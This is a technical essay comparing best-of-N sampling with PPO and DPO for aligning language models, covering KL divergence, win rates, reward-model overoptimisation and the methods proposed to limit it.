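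The proof assumes that the scorer ranks correctly and that no two responses tie. It also treats the responses as a continuum. Gui and colleagues show that the error from this simplification vanishes as the probability of the most likely response approaches zero. The simplification is therefore reasonable for open-ended writing, but not for questions with only a few likely answers.

A more serious restriction is that the result covers win rates against the reference model and fails for a fixed comparison answer. Suppose that answer beats 90% of the model's responses. Best of 4 then wins 34% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. At the same KL divergence, a distribution that made every winning response about 5.5 times as likely, and every losing one about half as likely, would win 55% of the time. Best-of-N does worse because it favours responses that win by a wide margin over those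 that barely win, although each counts as one win. Constructing the better distribution requires knowing which responses beat the comparison answer, so it isn't a practical alternative. But best-of-N's near-optimality against the reference model still doesn't carry over to the comparisons in the DPO paper.

A method with a good win rate for its KL divergence may still use more computation than necessary. Beirami and colleagues analyse an alternative to best-of-N called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one scores above a threshold. If a fraction $w$ of responses pass, it needs $1/w$ draws on average, has a win rate of $1-w/2$ and has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$. It matches the win rate of best of 64 with about 33 draws on average instead of 64, but its KL divergence is 3.48 nats instead of 3.17. It also needs a suitable threshold for each prompt, while best-of-N needs only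 a value of N.

Whether the lower KL divergence is worth the extra draws depends on which of the model's abilities it helps preserve. Researchers treat low KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept abilities the reward doesn't measure. Gui and colleagues caution that the two are only loosely related, since models with the same KL divergence can behave very differently.

### A different target from PPO and DPO

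Best-of-N and preference training would differ even if both worked perfectly. The optimal policy under the standard objective behind PPO and DPO multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. That factor depends on the size of the reward, while best-of-N depends only on how the samples' rewards rank.

In this example, a model has four equally likely responses. Their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one case, and 0, 1, 2 and 6 in the other. The table shows how often each method would return each response, with $\beta=1$.

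| Response | Best of 4, either case | Exponential, top reward 3 | Exponential, top reward 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Third | 5.9% | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| Second | 25.4% | 23.7% | 1.8% |
| Best | 68.4% | 64.4% | 97.3% |

When the best response has a reward of 3, best-of-N and the exponential solution behave much alike. Raising that reward to 6 makes the exponential solution return the response almost every time but has no effect on best-of-N.

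Which behaviour is preferable depends on whether the size of the reward means anything. Under the Bradley-Terry model, differences in reward are meaningful because they determine how reliably people prefer one response to another. Gui and colleagues argue that judgments of which response is better establish only an order, which makes win rate the natural goal. They accept that when rewards have an absolute scale, a narrow win and a large one should count differently. For example, a developer choosing between medical answers would want a much safer answer to count for more than a slightly clearer one.

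The two targets coincide exactly under one condition, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) identify in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. The rewards must have a maximum $b$, and their shortfall from it must be exponentially distributed with mean $s$. A response with reward $r$ then beats a fraction $u=e^{(r-b)/s}$ of the others. The best-of-N factor is proportional to $u^{N-1}$, which is exponential in the reward and matches the preference-training solution with $\beta=s/(N-1)$. This would describe a model whose responses are mostly close to the best possible, with a thinning tail of worse ones. Normally distributed rewards don't meet the condition.

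The exact match also requires a continuum of responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar calculate that, for $d$ equally likely outputs with rewards of the corresponding form, the KL divergence between the two distributions is about $N/(8(N-2)d^2)$ when $d$ is large. With 100 outputs and N = 10, the divergence is under 0.00002 nats, so the effect of a finite vocabulary is negligible compared with that of the shape of the rewards.

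For very long responses, the two targets can converge without that condition. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) consider a model that writes each token independently and a reward that is the sum of separate rewards for each token. They show that best-of-N and the exponential solution approach the same expected reward when N grows exponentially with response length. They also prove that, at a given KL limit, any method whose expected reward is close enough to the optimum must have nearly the same distribution as the optimal method. In a small example with three tokens to choose from, responses ten tokens long and N of about 3, the average mix of tokens from best-of-N was already very close to the optimum.

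Real language models don't write tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the independence assumption by letting each step depend on the recent context, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring steps. They prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the exponential solution, divided by the length, approaches zero. This is a weak form of closeness, since a small difference per token can add up to a large one over a whole response.

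The required N is also impractically large for long texts. At 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token summary needs about 150 samples, but a 500-token answer needs about $5\times10^{21}$. And the reward for a text isn't simply the sum of rewards for its parts, since one false statement can ruin an otherwise good summary. These theorems may explain why best-of-N does so well against reinforcement learning in practice, but they don't establish that the two are equivalent at N = 128.

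A small change to the selection rule brings best-of-N closer to the exponential target. *Soft* best-of-N picks randomly among the N candidates, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. As $\lambda$ approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a fixed $\lambda$, the KL divergence between the exponential solution with $\beta=\lambda$ and this method is at most

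$$\log\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{N}\right)$$

where CV is the standard deviation of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the reference model's responses, divided by its mean. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the bound at N = 64 is about 0.03 nats for $\lambda=1$ and 0.61 nats for $\lambda=0.5$. The sharper target needs more samples because it relies on rarer responses.

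## When the scorer is wrong: plateaus and declines

Real scorers misrank responses, and best-of-N favours the ones whose scores are too high. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and tends to overpay because the highest of many estimates is probably too high. The problem gets worse with more samples, just as it does with more bidders.

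### Why selection picks up errors

Suppose a response's proxy score is its gold score plus an independent error. Both average zero, with variances $v_G$ for quality and $v_E$ for error. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}=s]=\frac{v_G}{v_G+v_E}\,s$$

A response's score combines its quality with the scorer's error. If errors vary as much as quality does, error makes up half of any high score on average. Such a scorer still orders 75% of random pairs correctly.

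At N = 64, the selected response has an average proxy score of about 3.3, measured in standard deviations of quality. Only half of that, 1.66, is quality, and the other half is scorer error. With a perfect scorer, the average quality would be 2.34. Doubling N to 128 raises the quality from 1.66 to 1.83 and the error by the same amount.

At every N, this scorer gives about 71% of the improvement that a perfect one would. Each additional sample adds less, but quality never falls. Matching a perfect scorer's best of 64 takes about 1,300 samples.

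Gao and colleagues derive this formula and show that it also holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a narrow range. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their own curves did fall at large N, so they concluded that something besides this kind of noise must have contributed to the decline.

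### How quality can fall

Quality can fall as N grows only if the highest-scoring responses are worse, on average, than those with moderately high scores. Rare but large scoring errors are enough to cause this. Suppose a scorer is perfect except on one response in 1,000, which is of average quality but has formatting that earns it a higher score than any ordinary response.

| N | Chance of returning an overrated response | Average quality |
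|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.20 |
| 128 | 12.0% | 2.28 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.19 |

Quality peaks near N = 128, even though this scorer orders about 99.9% of random pairs correctly.

The scorer's errors can also grow as responses become less like the ones it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers where longer was always better. The model learns to reward length, and selection eventually reaches answers so long that more length no longer helps. They call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart and expect it to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

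Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as N grows, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If the example above also included one response in a million that was excellent and outscored even the overrated ones, quality would rise, fall as the overrated responses were chosen more often, and rise again once N reached the millions. The theorem does hold for best-of-N if average quality, plotted against the scorer's ranking, changes direction at most once. Many scorers may meet this condition, but best-of-N doesn't guarantee it.

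### A law for overoptimisation

Human judgments are too expensive for measuring a whole curve precisely, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with scores from a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. In the main experiments, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote the candidates, a proxy chose among them, and the gold model scored the choice.

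The gold score rose and then fell, and a simple formula fitted the curves:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$R$ is the improvement in gold score over a single sample. KL is the divergence of best-of-N from the reference model and depends only on N. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer.

The noise model accounts for the first term. With normally distributed scores, the expected best of N stays between 1.28 and 1.36 times $d$ from N = 2 to N = 60,000, so independent normal errors in the scorer lower $\alpha$ but leave quality almost linear in $d$. The term $\beta d^2$ measures the additional loss of quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to unfamiliar responses.

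The improvement peaks where its derivative, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the improvement is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and N is about 147.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Improvement R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
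| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The improvement stays within 5% of its peak between N = 64 and N = 1,000. A researcher who tested only the values in the DPO paper's appendix would see the curve level off between 64 and 128, with no sign that it later falls. The constants here are invented, but they show how easily the top of such a curve can be mistaken for a plateau.

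Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, before running the experiment with N up to 60,000. Its success there is good evidence for it, because they could not have adjusted it to fit those results. But the formula can't hold for arbitrarily large N. It implies that quality falls without limit, whereas best-of-N must eventually settle on the possible response with the highest proxy score, which has a finite quality.

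The artificial set-up also leaves out the mistakes in real labels and people's tendency to sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. The gold and proxy models came from the same GPT-3 family, so their scores may match each other more closely than a reward model's scores match people's judgments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and mention similar-looking curves from the WebGPT task.

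### Scorer size and training data

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked higher and at a larger N. A modest change in $\beta$ can greatly change the N at which the curve peaks, because N grows exponentially with $d^2$. In the worked example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from N = 147 to about 1,400 and raises the best improvement from 1 to 1.25.

More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, regardless of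 their size and amount of training data. This would be useful because a developer can measure that loss without running best-of-N.

The size of the model that generates the candidates mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at almost the same N.

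Results with real preference data are messier. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) tested four reward models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at eight values of N from 2 to 256, using 500 prompts from the Anthropic-HH dataset. GPT-4 judged the outputs with the DPO paper's instructions. A larger reward model also served as a judge, and Qin, Feng and Yang don't say which verdicts went into the curves.

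When a 1.4-billion-parameter model generated the candidates, win rates rose at first for all four scorers. They then peaked at N = 64 with the 410-million scorer and at N = 8 with the 2.8-billion one, although Gao and colleagues' results would suggest a later peak for the larger scorer. Win rates with the 1.1-billion scorer, TinyLlama, kept rising. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model generated the candidates, the smallest scorer showed the clearest upward trend, and win rates with the others rose unevenly.

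The exact peaks probably don't mean much, because with 500 prompts each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. On a nearly flat curve, chance largely decides which N comes out highest. Size is also a poor guide to accuracy here. TinyLlama's basic version ordered 69.4% of the dataset's test pairs correctly, slightly more than the 2.8-billion model's 68.4%, so the scorer with the steadiest gains was also the most accurate. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, since the smallest model ordered only 58.9% correctly and still peaked later than the largest.

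### Is best-of-N a good way to use an imperfect scorer?

Two theoretical papers co-authored by Adam Block appear to disagree about whether best-of-N is optimal. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds it suboptimal in general, even with the ideal N. Sriraman and Block find it optimal up to a logarithmic factor once N is tuned.

Huang and colleagues measure success by expected reward, the average true quality of the returned response. They measure the scorer's error as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, over the reference model's responses:

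$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the scorer's reward and $r^*$ the true one. As a standard of comparison they take a better target model $\pi^*$, and describe how well the reference model covers its responses by

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A large $C$ means that the target model relies on responses that the reference model rarely produces. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of sampling and scoring, there are cases where the result falls short of the target by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C=25$ and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.125.

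Best-of-N can do as well as any method if no response is much more likely under the target model than under the reference model. If the ratio of these two probabilities is moderate on average but very large for a few responses, another method can do better than best-of-N.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate against the reference model. Their scorer error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, is the share of random pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order, with half a point for a tie that should have been a win or a loss. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is at most

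$$N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}+\mathcal{E}_{M},\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

The second term measures the model's limits, as in the perfect-scorer case, and shrinks as N grows. The first term is new and grows with N. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely, so mistakes that are rare among ordinary responses can become at most N times as common among the selected ones. The best N balances the two terms, and no other method of sampling and scoring can improve on the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

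These results are compatible because they concern different goals. A rare, superb response can greatly raise the expected reward, but it counts as only one win in the win rate. According to Sriraman and Block, the hard cases behind the earlier lower bounds rely on such responses, which barely affect the win rate. When a response is either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and tuned best-of-N is optimal according to both papers.

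A scorer can also have a small error by one measure and a large error by the other. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the order of any pair. Conversely, suppose a tenth of a model's responses are excellent and the rest are almost equal. Tiny errors can then reorder the rest, so that the scorer misorders at least 20% of pairs however small its squared error is. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward, so their favourable result can't replace the earlier one.

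The DPO paper measures win rate, so Sriraman and Block's analysis is the more relevant of the two, but it gives no usable number there. With a scorer that misorders a quarter of pairs, the first term of their bound already exceeds 1 at N = 3, and a shortfall in win rate cannot be larger than 1. Yet best-of-N keeps improving indefinitely with the normal-error scorer described earlier, which has exactly this accuracy. The bound covers the worst scorer with a given error rate, and most scorers presumably do less harm. With one fixed human-written summary as the opponent, the bound is looser still, because its penalty for opponents that the reference model rarely matches would be extremely large.

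On the practical point the two papers agree. With an imperfect scorer, a large enough N can make best-of-N worse.

### Choosing N, or changing the rule

The simplest remedy is to find the best N on held-out data. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses responses with both proxy and true scores to find where true quality peaks. At the peak, true quality is uncorrelated with the logarithm of the scorer's ranking $u$ among the responses that best-of-N returns. The method can also tune the randomness of soft best-of-N, or the average number of draws in Best-of-Poisson, a variant that picks the number of samples at random for each prompt. In the paper's demonstration, it found the peak for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, and for soft best-of-N whenever the peak was reachable with the fixed number of samples. However, the method requires true scores, and the tuned N may not suit a different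 kind of prompt.

Huang and colleagues replace Best-of-N's selection rule with InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared deviation from 1 of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. It penalises large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. The ideal solution raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas the standard preference-training objective raises it exponentially with the score. The algorithm approximates this solution by accepting or rejecting samples at random, so drawing more samples brings it closer to a fixed target instead of pushing it towards more extreme scores.

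In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a general-purpose reward model called OASST, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy held steady. Sriraman and Block point out that, in these experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the new method or needed fewer samples. The new method therefore mainly protects against choosing N badly.

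Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule: draw N responses and return a random one from the top $1/M$ of them. With $M=64$ and N = 640, that means choosing at random from the ten highest-scoring responses. However large N gets, no response becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. In the earlier example with one overrated response in 1,000, average quality under this rule with $M=64$ approaches 2.37 as N grows, while ordinary best-of-N peaks at 2.28 and drops to 1.19 by N = 1,000. The developer still has to choose $M$, and the paper supports the rule with proofs, not experiments. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N isn't a concern.

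### Penalising unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared penalty too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. Their alternative, "caution", lowers the scores of individual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network does this well for responses like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unusual a response is. Their method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the response with the highest result. The extra computation is of the same order as scoring.

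The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to write answers and OASST to score them. Yu and colleagues trained the caution network only on responses to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model plus caution | Caution alone |
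|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on all three benchmarks. Surprisingly, the last column shows that on two of them, picking the most typical response and ignoring the reward model's score worked better than combining typicality with the score. The reward model must have been a very poor guide on those tasks, so part of caution's advantage comes from a weak baseline. Picking typical responses may also work for the same reason as majority voting, since a model's common answers are right more often than its odd ones. The method could do harm on open-ended writing, where the best response may well be unusual, and these experiments don't test that.

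### Problems with checkable answers

When an answer is either right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this fact to predict how accuracy on a single problem changes with N. At small N, the change depends on which group usually scores higher. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large N, the change depends only on the upper tails of the two groups' scores.

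| | Correct responses dominate the highest scores | Incorrect responses dominate the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct responses usually score higher** | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| **Incorrect responses usually score higher** | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the group with the larger standard deviation wins in the end. A decline is therefore possible with normal scores after all, provided that the scorer is more erratic on wrong answers than on right ones. The noise model ruled this out by assuming that errors have nothing to do with quality. With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong responses, the two maxima draw level at roughly

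$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, $n^*$ is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.4 instead, it is only 23. The formula only roughly estimates where the decline begins.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score an existing collection of responses to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, but incorrect ones often had more variable scores, a combination that makes best-of-N accuracy rise and then fall as N grows.

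They also propose a way to stop early without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 samples, the program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the higher-scoring one as the correct responses. Sampling stops if the lower-scoring one is more spread out and the number of samples has exceeded the estimated $n^*$. With RAMO, the reward model most prone to declines, this method beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy fell at large N, and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising, it didn't improve accuracy. The method adapts to each problem, unlike a single tuned N, but it depends on wrong answers scoring lower on average and on the scores forming two recognisable groups.

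Even when quality keeps rising with N, a flawed scorer slows the rise. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with N under perfect selection, but only as a power of N when scores are normally distributed, so a curve that is still rising can look flat over the range a researcher tests.

### Telling the causes of a plateau apart

A win rate may stop rising for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. The model may be unable to produce better responses, the scorer may fail to rank the better ones highest, or the judge may be too noisy to detect further gains.

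A judge that examines every candidate can separate the model's limits from the scorer's errors. Yano and colleagues use an answer key as the judge and find that the gap between perfect selection and the scorer's selection often widens with N. For summaries or dialogue, one judge can pick the best candidate and a second can evaluate both that judge's picks and the scorer's. If the first judge's picks keep improving with N while the scorer's don't, the scorer is causing the plateau or decline.

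Judge noise needs a separate check because it shrinks measured gains. If a judge reverses a share $e$ of its verdicts at random, a true win rate $w$ is measured as $e+(1-2e)w$. At $e=0.2$, the measured win rate cannot exceed 80%, and a true gain of 3 percentage points shows up as 1.8. Reducing the margin of error on that gain to 1.8 points takes about 5,900 prompts at each N.

Comparing two values of N directly takes far fewer prompts than comparing each with a single sample. With a perfect scorer, best of 32 and best of 128 beat a single sample 97.0% and 99.2% of the time. The rates measured with the noisy judge would be 78.2% and 79.5%, which looks like a plateau. But best of 128 beats best of 32 in 80% of direct comparisons. The same judge would reduce that to a measured 68%, which a hundred prompts are enough to distinguish from 50%.

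Testing a much larger N can also help. The curve doesn't turn down just because the model has reached its ceiling or the judge makes random errors at a constant rate, so a clear decline suggests that the scorer is wrong, or at least that it disagrees with the judge. Looking at each prompt separately can help too, because the average can stay flat while results improve on some prompts and get worse on others.

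| Check | Model at its ceiling | Erring scorer | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge picks from the same candidates | Little gain | Clear gain | Little visible gain |
| Best of 128 against best of 32 | About 50% | About 50% or lower | Above 50% |
| N far beyond the plateau | Flat | May fall | Flat |

More than one cause can be present at once, so real results will seldom match a column exactly.

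The plateau in the DPO paper is compatible with all three explanations. Rafailov and colleagues could have narrowed them down by rescoring the same 128 candidates with a second, better reward model, which would have required new GPT-4 judgments but no new responses. If the plateau had moved when the scorer changed, the model's ceiling could not have been its cause.

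## What a tie with best-of-N shows about a trained model

The DPO paper's dialogue experiment used best of 128 both as a baseline and as a stand-in for a PPO model, which the researchers didn't have. Rafailov and colleagues called it "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". They reasoned that PPO and best-of-N use the same reward model, and that best of 128 performs about as well with it as PPO would. DPO matched best of 128, so it should perform at about PPO's level.

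This argument works only if best of 128 is at least as good as a well-run PPO model. Otherwise, DPO could tie with best of 128 and still be worse than PPO. If PPO usually does worse than best of 128, the tie is a better result for DPO than the paper claimed.

Small gaps between roughly equal methods can also add up. If DPO is within 4 percentage points of best of 128, and best of 128 is within 4 points of PPO, DPO could be as much as 8 points behind PPO.

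Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a PPO model that failed to beat the base model, even though its file name suggests it has about 6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the base model. This gives little reason to doubt PPO itself, because they tried only one PPO model, and such a poor result suggests a problem with its training or with how they prompted it.

### One reward model, two ways of using it

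The claim that PPO and best-of-N optimise the same reward is the easiest to defend, because a researcher can use one reward model for both. Both methods then inherit that model's errors. For example, if it scores long replies too highly, PPO will train the language model to write them and best-of-N will select them.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N followed fairly similar curves when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which gives some support for treating the two alike. The gain in proxy score is therefore a reasonable guide to the gain in real quality for either method.

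The curves still differed. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. The two methods differ most in how far they can raise the proxy score, even when they share a reward model.

### How far PPO can go

Some earlier results suggest that best-of-N is at least as good as PPO. In WebGPT, human judges preferred best of 64 over the unselected model more often than they preferred PPO over that model, and Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated best-of-N and PPO about equal at equal reward. The DPO paper's evidence from Reddit summaries is weaker. It includes no win rate for best-of-N, so best-of-N could have been better than PPO there, equal to it or much worse.

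The higher peak that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning suggests the opposite. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-N draws every candidate from the original model, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. PPO repeatedly changes the model it samples from, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

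In the DPO paper's film-review experiment, the PPO runs had KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Best-of-128 reaches 3.86 nats, and best-of-N would need about 440,000 samples to reach 12.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised, because a change to the model can raise it without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. But PPO's larger divergence does allow it to write often what the original model almost never writes, while best of 128 can't make any response more than 128 times as likely as it was under the original model.

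For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted the gold score had a logarithm where the best-of-N law has a plain $d$:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

This peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Going past the peak costs less than it does with best-of-N. At twice the peak's distance, the best-of-N formula has lost the whole improvement, while the reinforcement-learning formula still has 61% of it, whatever the constants are. (Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ has the same value in the two formulas, and Gao and colleagues warn that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d=0$.)

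PPO ran mostly on default settings in this artificial set-up and, in the main experiments, without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't measurably improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence, although the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. PPO's higher peak might not appear in other set-ups, but it does show that best of 128 can't safely be treated as an upper limit for PPO.

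### A working PPO model on the same dialogue data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, made the comparison that the DPO paper lacked. They trained PPO and DPO models on Anthropic-HH, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also trained code-writing models on two sets of programming-contest problems, APPS and CodeContest.

The table adds three changes to a basic version of PPO, one at a time. The first is advantage normalisation, which puts the training signal on a standard scale. This signal measures how much better or worse each response did than expected. The second is using much larger batches of responses for each update. The third is letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training instead of staying fixed. The dialogue column gives the average score from a separate reward model not used in training. The APPS columns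 give pass@5 for a 34-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On dialogue, even basic PPO improved greatly on the SFT model, so PPO can work on this dataset. On APPS, basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues therefore had a fair complaint that PPO is hard to run, and the result of a comparison with PPO depends heavily on who ran PPO.

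DPO's dialogue score was 0.611, less than halfway from the SFT model to the best PPO model. Basic PPO beat DPO, so the three changes don't explain PPO's lead on this measure. GPT-4 also preferred PPO, but by a smaller margin. The table includes an iterative version of DPO, in which the model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs.

| Comparison on Anthropic-HH | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
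|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO against the dataset's preferred reply | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| DPO against the dataset's preferred reply | 55% | 21% | 24% |

If a tie counts as half a win, PPO and DPO have win rates of 67.5% and 65.5% against the preferred replies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those rates imply that PPO would win about 52% of direct comparisons with DPO, but it won 56%. Comparing each model with the preferred replies understated the difference between them, which is a reason to be careful with the DPO paper's indirect comparison between DPO and best of 128.

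A lead of 42% to 30% is statistically significant only with about 190 prompts or more. The lead is also modest, since PPO won 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Volunteers in the DPO paper's human study preferred DPO to PPO on summaries at the same rate. Which method does better may well depend on the task, the model and the care taken with each.

The gap was wider on other datasets. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions where safety takes priority over helpfulness, the best-prepared DPO model gave safe answers 95.8% of the time and PPO 99.5%, but the dataset's own scoring model rated PPO's answers much more helpful. On APPS, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model at all three model sizes. On CodeContest, ordinary DPO solved no problems and often wrote meaningless code.

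Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO can surpass DPO on every task they tested. They didn't compare either method with a reward model's choice among N dialogue replies, so we can't tell from their results which step of the proxy argument fails. Best of 128 might have tied with their DPO model and lost to PPO, or beaten both. Their results do show that the argument's conclusion that DPO performs at PPO's level on this dataset doesn't hold for every model.

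### Why DPO can part company with both

In both PPO and best-of-N, the reward model scores text that the language model has just generated. Ordinary DPO trains the model only on a fixed set of pairs, often generated by another model, so the model gets no feedback on its own responses.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, DPO can favor a response that nobody has judged. The reference model gives response A half the time, response B half the time and response C never. The training data contains one pair, in which A beats B. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is as low as possible once B has probability zero. A model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time meets that condition. PPO can't reach this result, because its KL penalty for a response the reference model never writes would be infinite. Best-of-N can't reach it either, because C would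 never appear among the candidates.

They prove that every policy that exactly solves PPO's problem also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimise the DPO loss without solving PPO's problem. The proof is about ideal solutions. In practice, DPO starts from the reference model and takes small steps, and a language model gives nearly every text some probability, so training needn't end up near C.

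But it does sometimes drift that way. On SafeRLHF, a DPO model that started from general instruction-following data gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe responses before DPO, so that the preference pairs were closer to its own outputs, raised this to 71.8%. Rafailov and colleagues also trained first on the preferred replies in their dialogue experiment, so this problem should have affected their DPO model less.

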